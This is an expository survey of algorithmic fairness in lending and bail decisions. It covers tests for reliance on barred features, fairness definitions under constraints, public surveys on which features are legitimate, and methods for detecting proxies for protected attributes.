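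If the search covers every route without finding a pair, then no pair exists. Proving this is much harder than finding a pair. Huang and colleagues built five networks that could not depend on age, by setting every weight leading out of the age input to zero, and gave the program 30 minutes to check each one. It confirmed only two, one in 40 seconds and the other two seconds before the limit. Anyone who could read the weights would have seen immediately that none of the five depended on age. For a lender that wants to prove it does not use a feature, leaving the feature out of the classifier is far easier than showing afterwards that it has no effect.

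Sampling is useful even with full access. A solver may find a pair that proves reliance, but the pair may describe an applicant unlike anyone who has ever applied, so it doesn't show how many people the reliance affects. A sample of real applicants gives a rough estimate of that number.

### The reasons behind a decision

An auditor with access to the classifier can also examine why it made a decision. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a sufficient reason as a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever the person's other features are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed. A decision can have several sufficient reasons.

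One example is a college that admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Sex and home town are barred features. Bob has good grades and comes from a rich town, but he failed the exam. His two sufficient reasons for admission, "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich town", both contain a barred feature. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her sufficient reasons are "good grades and passed the exam" and "good grades and rich town", and the first of these contains no barred feature.

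Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing barred features alone can reverse a decision exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a barred feature. Bob's admission depends on his sex and home town in this way, but Lisa's does not. Darwiche and Hirth also prove that a classifier relies on a barred feature exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that contains a barred feature. Lisa's second reason contains one, so the college's classifier relies on a barred feature, even though changing her sex or home town would not affect her own result. Good grades alone do not guarantee a place, so there must be someone with good grades whose result would change if a barred feature changed. Heather and Nancy both have good grades and failed the exam, but only Heather comes from a rich town, and only she is admitted.

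The same is true of a steady earner from group A under the lender's most accurate classifier. "Steady income" and "group A" are each sufficient for approval. The pair test would find nothing wrong with the decision on this applicant, but the second reason shows that the classifier uses group. However, the auditor needs the classifier in the form of a suitable logical circuit. Darwiche and Hirth can then compute a compact description of all the sufficient reasons in time proportional to the circuit's size.

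### When no comparison person can exist

Darwiche and Hirth's results, like the ordinary pair test, assume that every combination of features is possible. Cooper and Bousdira show that constraints, which rule out some combinations, can make a harmless rule look discriminatory, as with the separate "male" and "female" columns, and can also hide discrimination.

In the parental-leave example, the law lets only women take three months of parental leave. Suppose a company pays a bonus to men but not to women, and consider a woman who has taken the leave. She is refused the bonus only because of her sex, but the pair test can't prove it, because an auditor would have to compare her with a man who had taken three months of parental leave, and there are none. The auditor could still use the test to show that the classifier as a whole relies on sex, by comparing a man and a woman who had taken no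 leave.

In their more complicated adoption example, an agency considers a child and two prospective parents, and knows whether the child is the same race as each parent and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Cooper and Bousdira suppose that the agency may legitimately prefer parents of the child's race but must not discriminate against mixed-race couples, so the parents' match with each other is barred. If any two of the three matches hold, so does the third, so only five of the eight combinations are possible. The last three columns of this table give the decisions under three possible rules.

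| Child matches parent 1 | Child matches parent 2 | Parents match each other (barred) | Approve if both match the child, or if neither does but they match each other | Approve if both match the child | Approve if at least one matches the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
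| No | No | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

The longest rule approves every same-race couple and refuses every mixed-race one, whatever the child's race, so its decisions match the barred column in every row. Someone who forgot that some combinations are impossible would miss this and say that the agency approved the family in the top row because both parents match the child, which would be a legitimate reason.

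### Explanations without barred features

Cooper and Bousdira solve this by asking whether a decision has a fair explanation. Their explanations are like sufficient reasons, with two changes to account for constraints. First, the facts have to guarantee the decision only among people who can exist. Second, an explanation does not count if another one covers all the same people and more. Under the longest adoption rule, "both parents match the child" covers only the top row, while "the parents match each other" covers the top and bottom rows, so only the second counts. A fair explanation contains no barred feature, and this approval has no fair explanation.

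A classifier is existentially fair if every decision has at least one fair explanation, and universally fair if every explanation of every decision is fair. Constrained unawareness applies the pair test only to people who can exist. Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies constrained unawareness.

The other two adoption rules show the difference between existential and universal fairness. If the agency requires both parents to match the child, it can explain each refusal by pointing to a parent who does not match. But it can also explain refusing any mixed-race couple by saying that they are mixed-race, because two parents of different races can never both match the child. This rule is therefore existentially but not universally fair. Requiring at least one parent to match is universally fair, and it lets mixed-race couples adopt.

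A classifier can also pass constrained unawareness without being existentially fair. Cooper and Bousdira imagine a company that lets staff work from home if they have recently taken parental leave before or after a birth, except for part-time staff who took both. The rule doesn't mention sex, but women at this company who give birth must take both periods of leave, and part-time men are not allowed to take both. As a result, no part-time woman can work from home, but a part-time man who takes either period of leave can. When the company refuses a part-time woman who has taken her leave, the only explanation that counts is that she is a woman who works part-time. No pair test could find this, because no man has the same record.

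Cooper and Bousdira prove that constrained unawareness, existential fairness and universal fairness are equivalent when no constraint links barred features to legitimate ones. Any possible set of barred values can then occur with any possible set of legitimate values, so everyone has a comparison person for every possible change of barred features. If a classifier treats each person the same as their comparison people, a barred fact can never help guarantee a decision, and no explanation will contain one. The invented lender's data has no such constraint, so its auditor needs only the ordinary pair test.

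Whether a classifier is existentially fair can depend on whether one legitimate feature or two carry the same information about group, which seems hard to justify. Suppose group is the only barred feature, everyone in group A lives in the North, everyone in group B lives in the South, and a lender approves only people from the North. "Lives in the North" and "belongs to group A" cover exactly the same people, so both count as explanations, and the classifier is existentially fair. But if the lender had to combine two legitimate features to work out someone's group, each combination could cover fewer people than the group itself. Only the explanation by group would then count, and the classifier would fail.

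Under universal fairness, the lender is unfair in both cases. But when district and group match perfectly, the definition also bars the lender from using district at all, because every explanation that mentions district has an equivalent that mentions group. Cooper and Bousdira note that constraints can be so tight that only trivial classifiers are universally fair. They let the choice between the two definitions depend on the field of application. All of their tests also require strict rules about which combinations of feature values are possible, whereas most proxies are only statistically associated with the barred feature.

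### How hard the tests are to run

Testing constrained unawareness is coNP-complete. "CoNP" means that whenever the answer is no, there is a short proof of it, in this case the pair. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other with this property. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly. To prove the result, Cooper and Bousdira start with any logical formula of a certain kind and build a classifier that approves everyone with the barred feature, and approves everyone else only if the formula is true of them. This classifier ignores the barred feature exactly when the formula is always true, and checking that is a well-known coNP-complete problem. The construction needs no constraints, so the ordinary pair test is just as hard.

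In practice, an auditor can run this test with one call to a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. The solver searches for two possible people who agree on every legitimate feature but get different decisions. If no such pair exists, the classifier passes. The auditor must be able to write both the classifier and the constraints as logical formulas. Researchers know how to do this for several kinds of model, including random forests (large collections of decision trees). One call can still take a very long time, and Huang and colleagues' unfinished searches on small networks suggest that this is a real obstacle.

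Tests based on explanations may be harder still. Existential fairness requires that for every person there is an explanation that no rival explanation beats, and each switch between "for every" and "there is" moves a problem up a level in a hierarchy of difficulty. Constrained unawareness is on the first level. Cooper and Bousdira place universal fairness, the stricter definition, no higher than the third level and existential fairness no higher than the fourth. These are only upper limits, so easier methods may exist.

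An auditor can often avoid the harder tests. Cooper and Bousdira prove that if a classifier satisfies constrained unawareness, a decision can lack a fair explanation only when the person's legitimate features reveal a barred one. At the company with the working-from-home rule, part-time staff who took both periods of leave must be women, and staff who took only one must be men. Staff who took no leave could be either, so the auditor doesn't need to look for fair explanations of decisions about them.

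## Grounds for calling a feature legitimate

Two studies of predictions about crime collect most of the reasons people give for barring a feature. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar et al., 2018) considers whether a feature reflects a person's own choices, how reliably it can be measured, whether using it invades privacy, and whether it is relevant to the outcome. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi et al., 2018) extends the list to eight properties, including whether using the feature harms protected groups.

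### Predictive relevance

The simplest argument is that a lender is entitled to seek borrowers who will repay, so it may use a feature that helps predict repayment. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) quotes the head of one lending company as saying that "all data is credit data". When American Express used data on where people shopped to set their credit limits, a spokesperson defended the practice as "purely math".

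Predictive relevance is too weak to show that a feature is legitimate, because almost anything can predict repayment a little. In many places hair length is a good guide to sex, so if men and women repay at different rates, hair length predicts repayment. Similarly, among the invented lender's applicants with unsteady incomes, about 55% of those in the North repay and about 43% of those in the South. District therefore passes a test of prediction, even though the whole difference comes from where the two groups live. Group membership passes the same test more easily. The test is still a good reason to leave out features that predict nothing.

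### A place in the true process

Sargeant and Magnusson propose a stricter test. They suppose that some true process produces the outcome from a set of true features, which nobody fully observes. A feature is non-legitimate if it would have no place in that process. Such a feature might help a lender with poor data, but it would not improve the predictions of a lender that had all the true features. The reasoning is that a lender may respond to real differences in risk but should not penalise someone for a fact that has nothing to do with whether they repay.

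Hair length fails this test, as it should. Nobody has a plausible explanation of why having long hair would make someone default, and a lender that knew an applicant's income, debts and employment would learn nothing more about the risk of default from hair length.

The same feature can be legitimate in one decision and not in another. Sargeant and Magnusson accept the use of postcodes in flood insurance, where a postcode carries information about the terrain and past flooding. They reject it in university admissions, where a postcode should have no bearing on an applicant's merit and probably stands in for race or social class.

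But read strictly, the definition makes postcodes non-legitimate in the flood example too, because a postcode does not make a house flood, and an insurer that knew each house's elevation and flood history would gain nothing from it. Sargeant and Magnusson call the postcode a "legitimate proxy" for the true geographical features, so its legitimacy depends on what it stands in for. The university example is also difficult, because a postcode may well predict a student's grades if it reflects the quality of local schools. It looks irrelevant only if the university is trying to measure merit in some sense that excludes the advantages of better schooling.

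In lending, district could stand in for the local job market, which affects repayment, or for race. In the invented example, district stands in only for group, but a real lender could not be sure of that. Sargeant and Magnusson accept that nobody observes the true process. They suggest checking how strongly a feature depends on a protected attribute, how much it adds to the prediction, and whether another feature would predict equally well while depending less on that attribute. A lender can at least estimate all three from its records.

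One objection is that a protected attribute can itself be predictive. In the invented data, repayment depends on group and income but not on district, so the definition on its own would admit group and exclude district. Sargeant and Magnusson answer by putting protected features in a separate category, which the law bars even if they predict the outcome. They take this from a Finnish credit-scoring case, in which the tribunal asked both whether a feature was relevant to repayment and whether the law allowed it. They also point out that insurers in Europe, which can no longer set premiums by sex, have to look for information more directly related to the risk.

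The invented lender could do the same by finding out why group B repays less often. If the reason were smaller savings, for example, the lender could record savings, and group might then add nothing to the prediction. If group still mattered, only the law would keep the lender from using it. The reply describes the law well, but it implies that being part of the true process is not enough to make a feature legitimate, so we still need a reason for barring some features that do affect the outcome.

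### Control and equality of opportunity

Whether a feature is legitimate may depend on whether people can control it. Luck egalitarians, who hold that people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of their bad luck, would object to penalising someone for something they did not choose. The questionnaire for COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, includes a question about whether the defendant's father or mother was ever arrested. Defendants have no control over this, whereas their own past offences are at least partly a matter of choice.

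The usual list of protected attributes does not closely match what people cannot control. People can change their religion and choose whether to marry, yet the law protects religion and marital status. Control is also a matter of degree. Participants in Kiviat's survey pointed out that medical bills can damage a credit score, rising rents can force someone to move, and a freezing winter can make heating bills unaffordable. A record of missed payments does not show whether the person was careless or ill.

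Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, turn the idea into a formal division of features. Circumstances, *c*, are the facts for which a person is not morally accountable. "Effort", *e*, covers everything for which they are, which is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word. Heidari and colleagues put race, gender and postcode among the circumstances, and job-related education and experience under effort. If *F*(· | *c*, *e*) is the distribution of benefits among people with circumstances *c* and effort *e*, a policy satisfies what they call Rawlsian equality of opportunity, after the philosopher John Rawls, when

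*F*(· | *c*, *e*) = *F*(· | *c*′, *e*) for every *e* and every pair *c*, *c*′.

People who make the same effort must therefore have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances. If the benefit is the loan itself, and every feature the lender uses counts as either circumstance or effort, this condition matches the definition of a legitimate classifier, with circumstances as the barred features.

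The main objection is that effort depends on circumstances. In the invented data, 60% of group A but only 40% of group B have steady incomes. If worse schools or prejudiced employers caused that gap, a lender that holds people accountable for their income also holds them partly accountable for their group membership.

The economist John Roemer proposes comparing each person with others in the same circumstances. He argues that the distribution of effort within such a group is a fact about the group, not about any member of it, so a person's effort should be measured by their rank within the group. Heidari and colleagues illustrate this with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance.

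| Applicant | Gender | Years of education | Rank within gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Woman | 5 | 1 |
| Anna | Woman | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | Man | 7 | 1 |
| Bob | Man | 5 | 2 |

The Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob the same prospects because they have the same education. Roemer's version gives Alice and Ben the same prospects because each ranks first, and may give Bob a worse job than Alice.

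Nobody can work out these ranks without knowing each applicant's gender, which is a serious problem for a division of inputs. Suppose the invented lender approved the top 60% of each group by income. It would approve all 300 steady earners in group A, and all 200 steady earners plus 100 unsteady ones in group B. The lender would be relying on group, because it would refuse every unsteady earner in group A but approve some in group B. Roemer's method also assumes that any difference in effort between groups comes from circumstances, an assumption that people who believe in individual responsibility may reject.

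Heidari and colleagues take no position on which features count as legitimate. They leave that to experts and the people affected, and note that Roemer would have each society decide democratically.

### Reliability and privacy

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that reliability and privacy both have parallels in the law of evidence. Courts require evidence that can be assessed reliably, since otherwise a measurement error could decide the case. COMPAS asks defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal. The answer is a poor measure of their attitude to crime, because most of them can guess which answer is safer.

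Arrest records are a harder case because a court can count arrests exactly, yet the count can be an unreliable measure of offending. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) describes the argument that police often arrest black men for minor offences but let white men go. Three arrests would then be weaker evidence of dangerousness for a black man than for a white man, so the size of the error would depend on race. A court could discard arrest records and lose the information they do contain, or it could let the tool take race into account when interpreting them. A concern for reliable measurement can therefore be a reason to use a protected attribute.

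The argument from privacy is that a decision-maker should not benefit from prying into facts that are nobody else's business. Courts exclude evidence from illegal searches for a similar reason. COMPAS asks whether defendants used hard drugs as juveniles, which many people would consider private.

Privacy is mainly a reason not to collect a fact, which is different from a reason not to base a decision on it. Kiviat notes that people may not mind who knows they are divorced and still think it unfair for a company to charge them more because of it. Many people regard their income as private, but a lender could hardly do without it. If someone has freely told a lender a private fact, we need a reason other than privacy to say that the lender must ignore it.

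### Effects on groups

A feature can also be objectionable because of the effects of using it. The argument is that some groups are already worse off, and a decision-maker should not use features that widen the gap. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues describe a related worry about vicious circles. If courts give longer sentences to people whose friends have criminal records, more people will have friends with long records, and the next round of sentences will be longer still.

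On its own, this ground bars too much. The invented lender would have equal approval rates for both groups if it approved everyone, but if it used income alone, it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Income therefore widens the gap by 20 percentage points, although everyone in the example agrees that income is legitimate. To allow income, we need one of the other grounds to justify the gap.

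It can also support using a protected attribute. Nyarko and colleagues cite evidence that tools that ignore gender overestimate the risk that women will reoffend. A tool that took gender into account would be more accurate and probably lead courts to detain fewer women before trial. Nyarko and colleagues connect this to an old dispute in American constitutional law. On one view, discrimination means classifying people by race or gender at all. On the other, it means deepening the inequality between groups, so a policy can acceptably take race into account if it reduces that inequality. A list of barred features fits the first view but can conflict with the second.

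### How people judge features

Since every ground has exceptions, some researchers have asked people directly which features are fair to use. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of two datasets, 200 people judged the features, which were nine facts about defendants in Broward County, Florida, in one and 30 about people stopped by New York police in the other. The researchers asked whether each feature was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk.

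The answers give three measures of how fair a set of features is. Feature-apriori fairness is the share of people who think every feature in the set is fair. If *U* is everyone in the survey and *U*<sub>*f*</sub> is those who accept feature *f*, the fairness of a set *F* is

|⋂<sub>*f*∈*F*</sub> *U*<sub>*f*</sub>| / |*U*|.

Feature-accuracy fairness is calculated in the same way, except that if a feature improves accuracy, the measure counts the people who would accept the feature if it did so. If a feature widens the gap in errors between groups, feature-disparity fairness counts only the people who would accept the feature despite that effect.

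All three measures put the features in a similar order. For the Florida defendants, people were most willing to accept features closely connected to the case, such as the current charge, and then the defendant's juvenile record. Age, sex and race came last. Acceptance rose when people imagined a gain in accuracy and fell sharply when they imagined a wider gap between groups. Very conservative people accepted more features than very liberal people, whose support also fell further when a feature widened the gap. Nyarko and colleagues report similar figures from an earlier survey of 100 people by the same group. If a feature made predictions more accurate, the share who thought it fair to use rose from 21% to 42% for race and from 26% to 55% for gender.

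Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine Florida features. Classifiers trained on the subsets that people considered fairest had small gaps in error rates between white and non-white defendants, because the accepted features happened to carry little information about race. The researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere. These classifiers were also less accurate, partly because many people thought it unfair to use age, a strong predictor.

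*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* looks at why people disagree. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 576 Americans about using ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire to decide who gets bail. The table gives the answers of the 196 who came from Mechanical Turk, leaving out neutral answers. The other 380, who were more representative of the country, ranked the features similarly but agreed with each other less.

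| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and home | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
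| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The people surveyed also rated the features on the eight properties, using a seven-point scale. Relevance mattered most by far. Each extra point for relevance multiplied by 2.47 the odds that someone would call a feature fair. The figures were 1.29 for causing the outcome, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for control. Privacy had a very small effect, and the two properties most closely connected with discrimination had no significant effect. None of the ten features was itself a protected attribute, so this does not show that people are indifferent to discrimination.

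A single statistical model could predict about 88% of the fairness judgements from these ratings. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mostly about the facts, especially about what causes what. If so, better evidence could settle some of the disputes. But "relevant for making this decision" means nearly the same as "fair to use". Someone who dislikes a feature may call it irrelevant for that reason, and then the model would be predicting a moral judgement from the same judgement in different words.

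### Credit, insurance and the effect of information

Kiviat surveyed 1,095 American adults in 2019 about 16 types of data that a car insurer might use and 16 that a lender might use. She told them that each type helped predict insurance claims or missed loan payments. Many still thought it unfair to use some of them, and their answers depended on whether an insurer or a lender was using the data. 75% thought it fair for an insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 33% thought it fair for a lender. For credit reports, the figures were 36% for insurers and 68% for lenders.

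People did not always accept data about a person's own actions, either. Web browsing, social media activity and grocery purchases were among the least acceptable types of data for both companies, alongside race and sex. When an insurer put a tracking device in a car, about 50% of people thought it fair to use data on how sharply someone braked and turned, but only about 30% thought the same of data on where or when they drove.

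In their written explanations, people who called a type of data fair usually said that it had a logical connection to the outcome. For example, someone who pays other bills on time will probably repay a loan. The most common objection was that the data grouped together people who were morally different. Someone may drive late at night because they have been drinking or because they work a night shift, and someone may move house because of an eviction or a better job. This objection is more precise than a general complaint about judging individuals by averages, and a possible remedy is to record the reason as well as the event.

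Opinions about whether a tool should use race or gender can depend on what people have been told. Nyarko and colleagues asked a representative sample of American adults to choose between tools for deciding whom to release before trial. With no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race and 65% preferred one that ignored gender. Those who first read a short passage about experts who thought that ignoring race or gender could lead to worse outcomes for black or female defendants had, on average, no clear preference. The researchers found similar effects among 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

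In another part of the experiment, people saw how many defendants each tool would release. Support for a tool that used race rose with the share of black defendants it released. When it released fewer black defendants than the race-blind tool, people answered almost the same way as those who had no information. This suggests many people had already assumed that using race would hurt black defendants.

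Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people see ignoring race as a way to protect disadvantaged groups, not as an absolute principle. That is plausible, but the passage about experts presented only one side, and it said that the tool that ignored race both misjudged risk and treated black defendants worse. Many people who then chose the tool that used race said they chose it because it would be more accurate, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from concern for black defendants and how much from wanting better predictions.

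In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no training in AI to write their own fairness criteria for a credit model based on the German Credit data. The participants wrote 47 criteria, of which 18 concerned how the model used features. Ten of those 18, from nine people, excluded certain features completely. One participant excluded gender and foreign-worker status, and also whether the applicant had a telephone, which no discrimination law protects.

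Others accepted gender as an input as long as it had no influence on the result. In a linear model, fixing a feature's weight at zero before training has the same effect as leaving the feature out, so these participants may have disagreed less than it seems. The study is too small to show how common any of these views are, and the researchers explained which features the law protects before participants wrote their criteria. The study does show that people given a free choice may bar features that a lawyer would not think of.

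### Whether agreement could justify a partition

People in these surveys mostly agree about features that closely resemble what the decision-maker wants to predict. They accept a defendant's criminal record for bail, past accidents for car insurance and past rent payments for a loan. Most reject race if they know nothing about the consequences of using it. They agree much less about features whose connection to the outcome needs explaining, such as personality.

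There is a reasonable case for calling a feature legitimate when the public agrees that it is. People have to live with the classifier's decisions, and they may know things about a feature that are missing from the data, such as why people on low incomes move house so often. A lender could also answer complaints better by pointing to public agreement than to the preference of whoever built its model.

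But a majority can be wrong about whether a feature is legitimate, and protected attributes exist partly because majorities have treated minorities badly. Kiviat mentions that employers could once defend paying married men more on the grounds that they had families to support. Wide acceptance of that argument did not make the higher pay fair to everyone else. The experiment on race-blind tools also shows that agreement can rest on a mistaken belief about consequences, so a survey that first explains the likely effects is a better guide than one that asks for a quick reaction.

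Each feature in a classifier may have majority support even if the classifier as a whole does not. Suppose a different third of people objects to each of three features. Two thirds of people accept each feature, but nobody thinks it fair to use all three. The measures in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* would correctly give this set a score of zero, but a lender that took a separate vote on each feature would use them all.

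Agreement is therefore most useful as a check on the other grounds. If a feature seems relevant to the outcome but people who understand its effects still overwhelmingly reject it, the lender has probably missed something. For many features, though, people don't agree. When Kiviat asked whether a lender could fairly consider how many addresses someone had lived at in the past five years, 36% of people said it was fair and 37% said unfair.

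## Proxies for protected attributes

In the invented example, district is the disputed feature because four fifths of group A live in the North and four fifths of group B live in the South. A lender that deletes the group column but keeps district can still treat the two groups differently. Writers usually call a feature like district a "proxy", but they use the word in at least four senses.

### Four meanings of the word

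A feature can be correlated with a protected attribute, let someone reconstruct the attribute, or predict the outcome only because of its link with the attribute. A model can also use the feature. The table gives measures of all four for district and income. The last row assumes a lender that approves everyone except unsteady earners in the South.

| Measure | District | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with group | 0.6 | 0.2 |
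| Applicants whose group one could guess correctly from the feature | 80% | 60% |
| Helps predict repayment once group is known | No | Yes |
| Decisions that change if each applicant gets a random applicant's value | 25% | 25% |

A feature can have a low correlation with a protected attribute and still reveal that attribute completely for some people, because correlation is an average over everyone. The Adult dataset, which contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, includes 23 people from Laos, all recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Native country reveals race for them, but it provides little information about the race of the great majority, who come from the United States.

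The framework in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) centres on the difference between being able to reconstruct an attribute ("proxy capacity") and using it ("proxy use"). A program could probably work out skin colour from almost any photograph of a face, but a system that takes such photographs as input does not necessarily treat people differently because of their skin colour.

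Some legal scholars call a feature a proxy only if it predicts the outcome because of its link with the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this view with an insurer that notices who belongs to a support group for Huntington's disease. Membership predicts medical costs only because it reveals a genetic mutation, so it is a proxy for the mutation. Now suppose that education both widens people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. An employer that scores the vocabulary in application letters would then disadvantage religious applicants, but on this view vocabulary would not be a proxy for religion, because it would predict ability through its link with education.

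By that standard, district is a proxy for group, but income is not. A lender that barred every feature correlated with group would have to exclude both features.

### Finding a proxy inside a model

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as using a proxy for a protected attribute when some step in its calculation is strongly associated with that attribute and changing the result of that step can change the decision.

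Four example banks illustrate the definition. The first asks for applicants' race and bases its decisions on it. The second gets the same result by using postcodes, which reveal race in this city. The third also uses postcodes, but it approves people from one mostly white area and one mostly black area, so its decisions are unrelated to race. The fourth uses postcodes to sort people by race, then hides this by also making offers to people who show little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down.

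The invented lender could do the same. Suppose half the applicants of every type are keen to borrow, and the lender approves keen applicants from the North and reluctant ones from the South. It approves 50% of each group, so comparing approval rates would show no disparity. But among keen applicants, it approves 80% of those in group A and only 20% of those in group B.

Datta and colleagues measure association on a scale from 0 to 1, where a feature scores highly only if it and the protected attribute predict each other. District scores 0.16 for its association with group, and income scores 0.01. They require prediction in both directions because, with enough inputs, the inputs together can predict almost any protected attribute, so a one-way test would flag nearly every model. The drawback is that a rare value gets a low score even if it reveals the attribute. For example, coming from Laos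 reveals a person's race but scores low because few people of that race come from Laos.

The definition also requires access to the model's code. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable conditions:

- Using the attribute itself counts as proxy use.
- Replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it still counts.
- Adding an input that the model ignores changes nothing.
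- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute has no proxy use.

They therefore examine the steps as the programmer wrote them or the training algorithm produced them. Two programs that always make the same decisions can then get different verdicts, and someone could hide a proxy by rewriting the program. The method is better suited to a lender checking its own model than to a regulator dealing with a dishonest lender.

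Their program flags every step in a model that exceeds chosen levels of association and influence, and asks a person to judge whether each use is acceptable. It can then repair the model by replacing a step with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy least. They tried this on a decision tree trained on the Adult data without the gender column, treating a prediction of high income as approval for a loan. The tree first split on "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repaired tree kept this split. The program had replaced a later split on education, which made relationship much less influential. That met the numerical limits, but many people would object to any use of whether an applicant is a husband.

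### Simple and complex proxies

A simple proxy is a single feature that reveals the protected attribute, while a complex proxy is a combination of features that does so. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that started admitting girls. Suppose it has 300 former pupils from before the change, who are all men, and 700 from after it, half of whom are women. Having attended the school is weak evidence of sex, since 65% of former pupils are men. Age alone is even weaker evidence. But anyone who attended the school and is old enough to have left before the change must be a man.

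Deleting every strong simple proxy does not solve this problem, because weak proxies can reveal group membership in combination. Suppose a lender uses 15 yes-or-no features. Each is "yes" for two thirds of group A and one third of group B, and the features are independent within each group. If the groups are the same size, any one feature identifies an applicant's group correctly 67% of the time, so a lender that deletes only features as revealing as district will keep all 15. Guessing group A for anyone with at least eight "yes" answers, and group B for everyone else, is right 91% of the time.

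Location data is a source of complex proxies. Weerts and colleagues point out that some advertising technology can locate a phone to the nearest metre, which is precise enough to distinguish the men's toilets in a building from the women's. A program that learns which advertisements people click on in which places could pick up this difference even if its data has no column for sex.

The most direct way to measure complex capacity is to train a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one that makes the decisions, so it can find the same kinds of pattern. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) does this for several well-known datasets and reports the AUC, which here is the chance that the model gives a random member of one group a higher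 score than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the invented lender, predicting from district alone gives an AUC of 0.80, and adding income raises it to 0.83. If the lender deleted district, income alone would give 0.60.

Ceccon and colleagues also tested whether strong proxies make biased records more harmful. In the training data, they changed good outcomes to bad ones for people in the disadvantaged group. They then compared how often the model correctly predicted good outcomes for people in each group who really had them. The table shows the gap between the groups.

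| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap with original records | Gap with all good outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A model can apply the false records specifically to the disadvantaged group only if its inputs indicate who belongs to that group. In the datasets with weak proxies, the false records harmed the advantaged group too, so the gap barely grew. Removing the features most correlated with the attribute, one after another, made the false records widen the gap less. Removing proxies can therefore be useful even when some information about the group remains.

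### A test for single features

Lenders that screen their features must decide how much a feature may reveal about a protected attribute. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes testing a feature by its most revealing value instead of its average association with the protected group.

The tester starts with one group and its share of the population, π, then divides the feature's values into regions. For a feature like district, each value is a region. A numerical feature such as age can be cut into ten equal parts. The tester finds the group's share of the people in each region and compares the largest share with a threshold, *T*.

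The threshold depends on how strong the evidence of group membership must be. Let *B* be the number of times more common a region is inside the group than outside it. By Bayes' rule, learning that someone is in the region multiplies the odds that they belong to the group by *B*:

*T* / (1 − *T*) = *B* × π / (1 − π),

which gives

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π).

For the invented lender, π is 0.5 for either group. Living in the North is four times as common in group A as in group B. With *B* = 4, the threshold is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Since 400 of the 500 applicants in the North belong to group A, the North reaches the threshold exactly and the test flags district. The South does the same for group B. Income passes easily, because the largest share is 0.6. (Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a lower confidence limit. If the 500 applicants were a sample from a larger population, that limit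 would be about 0.77 and district would pass.)

A simpler rule would flag any region where the group's share is 95% or more. Sharma rejects this because the evidence required would depend heavily on the group's size. The rule requires *B* = 19 for a group that makes up half the population but about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so it would hardly ever protect small minorities.

Fixing *B* has a cost too, as these results from the Adult data show. Sharma set *B* to 19.

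| Value | Group tested | Group's share among people with the value | Threshold | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Men | 100.0% | 97.5% | 0.225 |
| Wife | Women | 99.9% | 90.4% | 0.055 |
| Works in a private household | Women | 94.2% | 90.4% | 0.004 |
| From Vietnam | Asian or Pacific Islander | 97.7% | 37.9% | 0.006 |
| From the United States | Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.0% | 37.9% | 0.035 |
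| From Ecuador | "Other" race | 26.7% | 13.7% | 0.001 |

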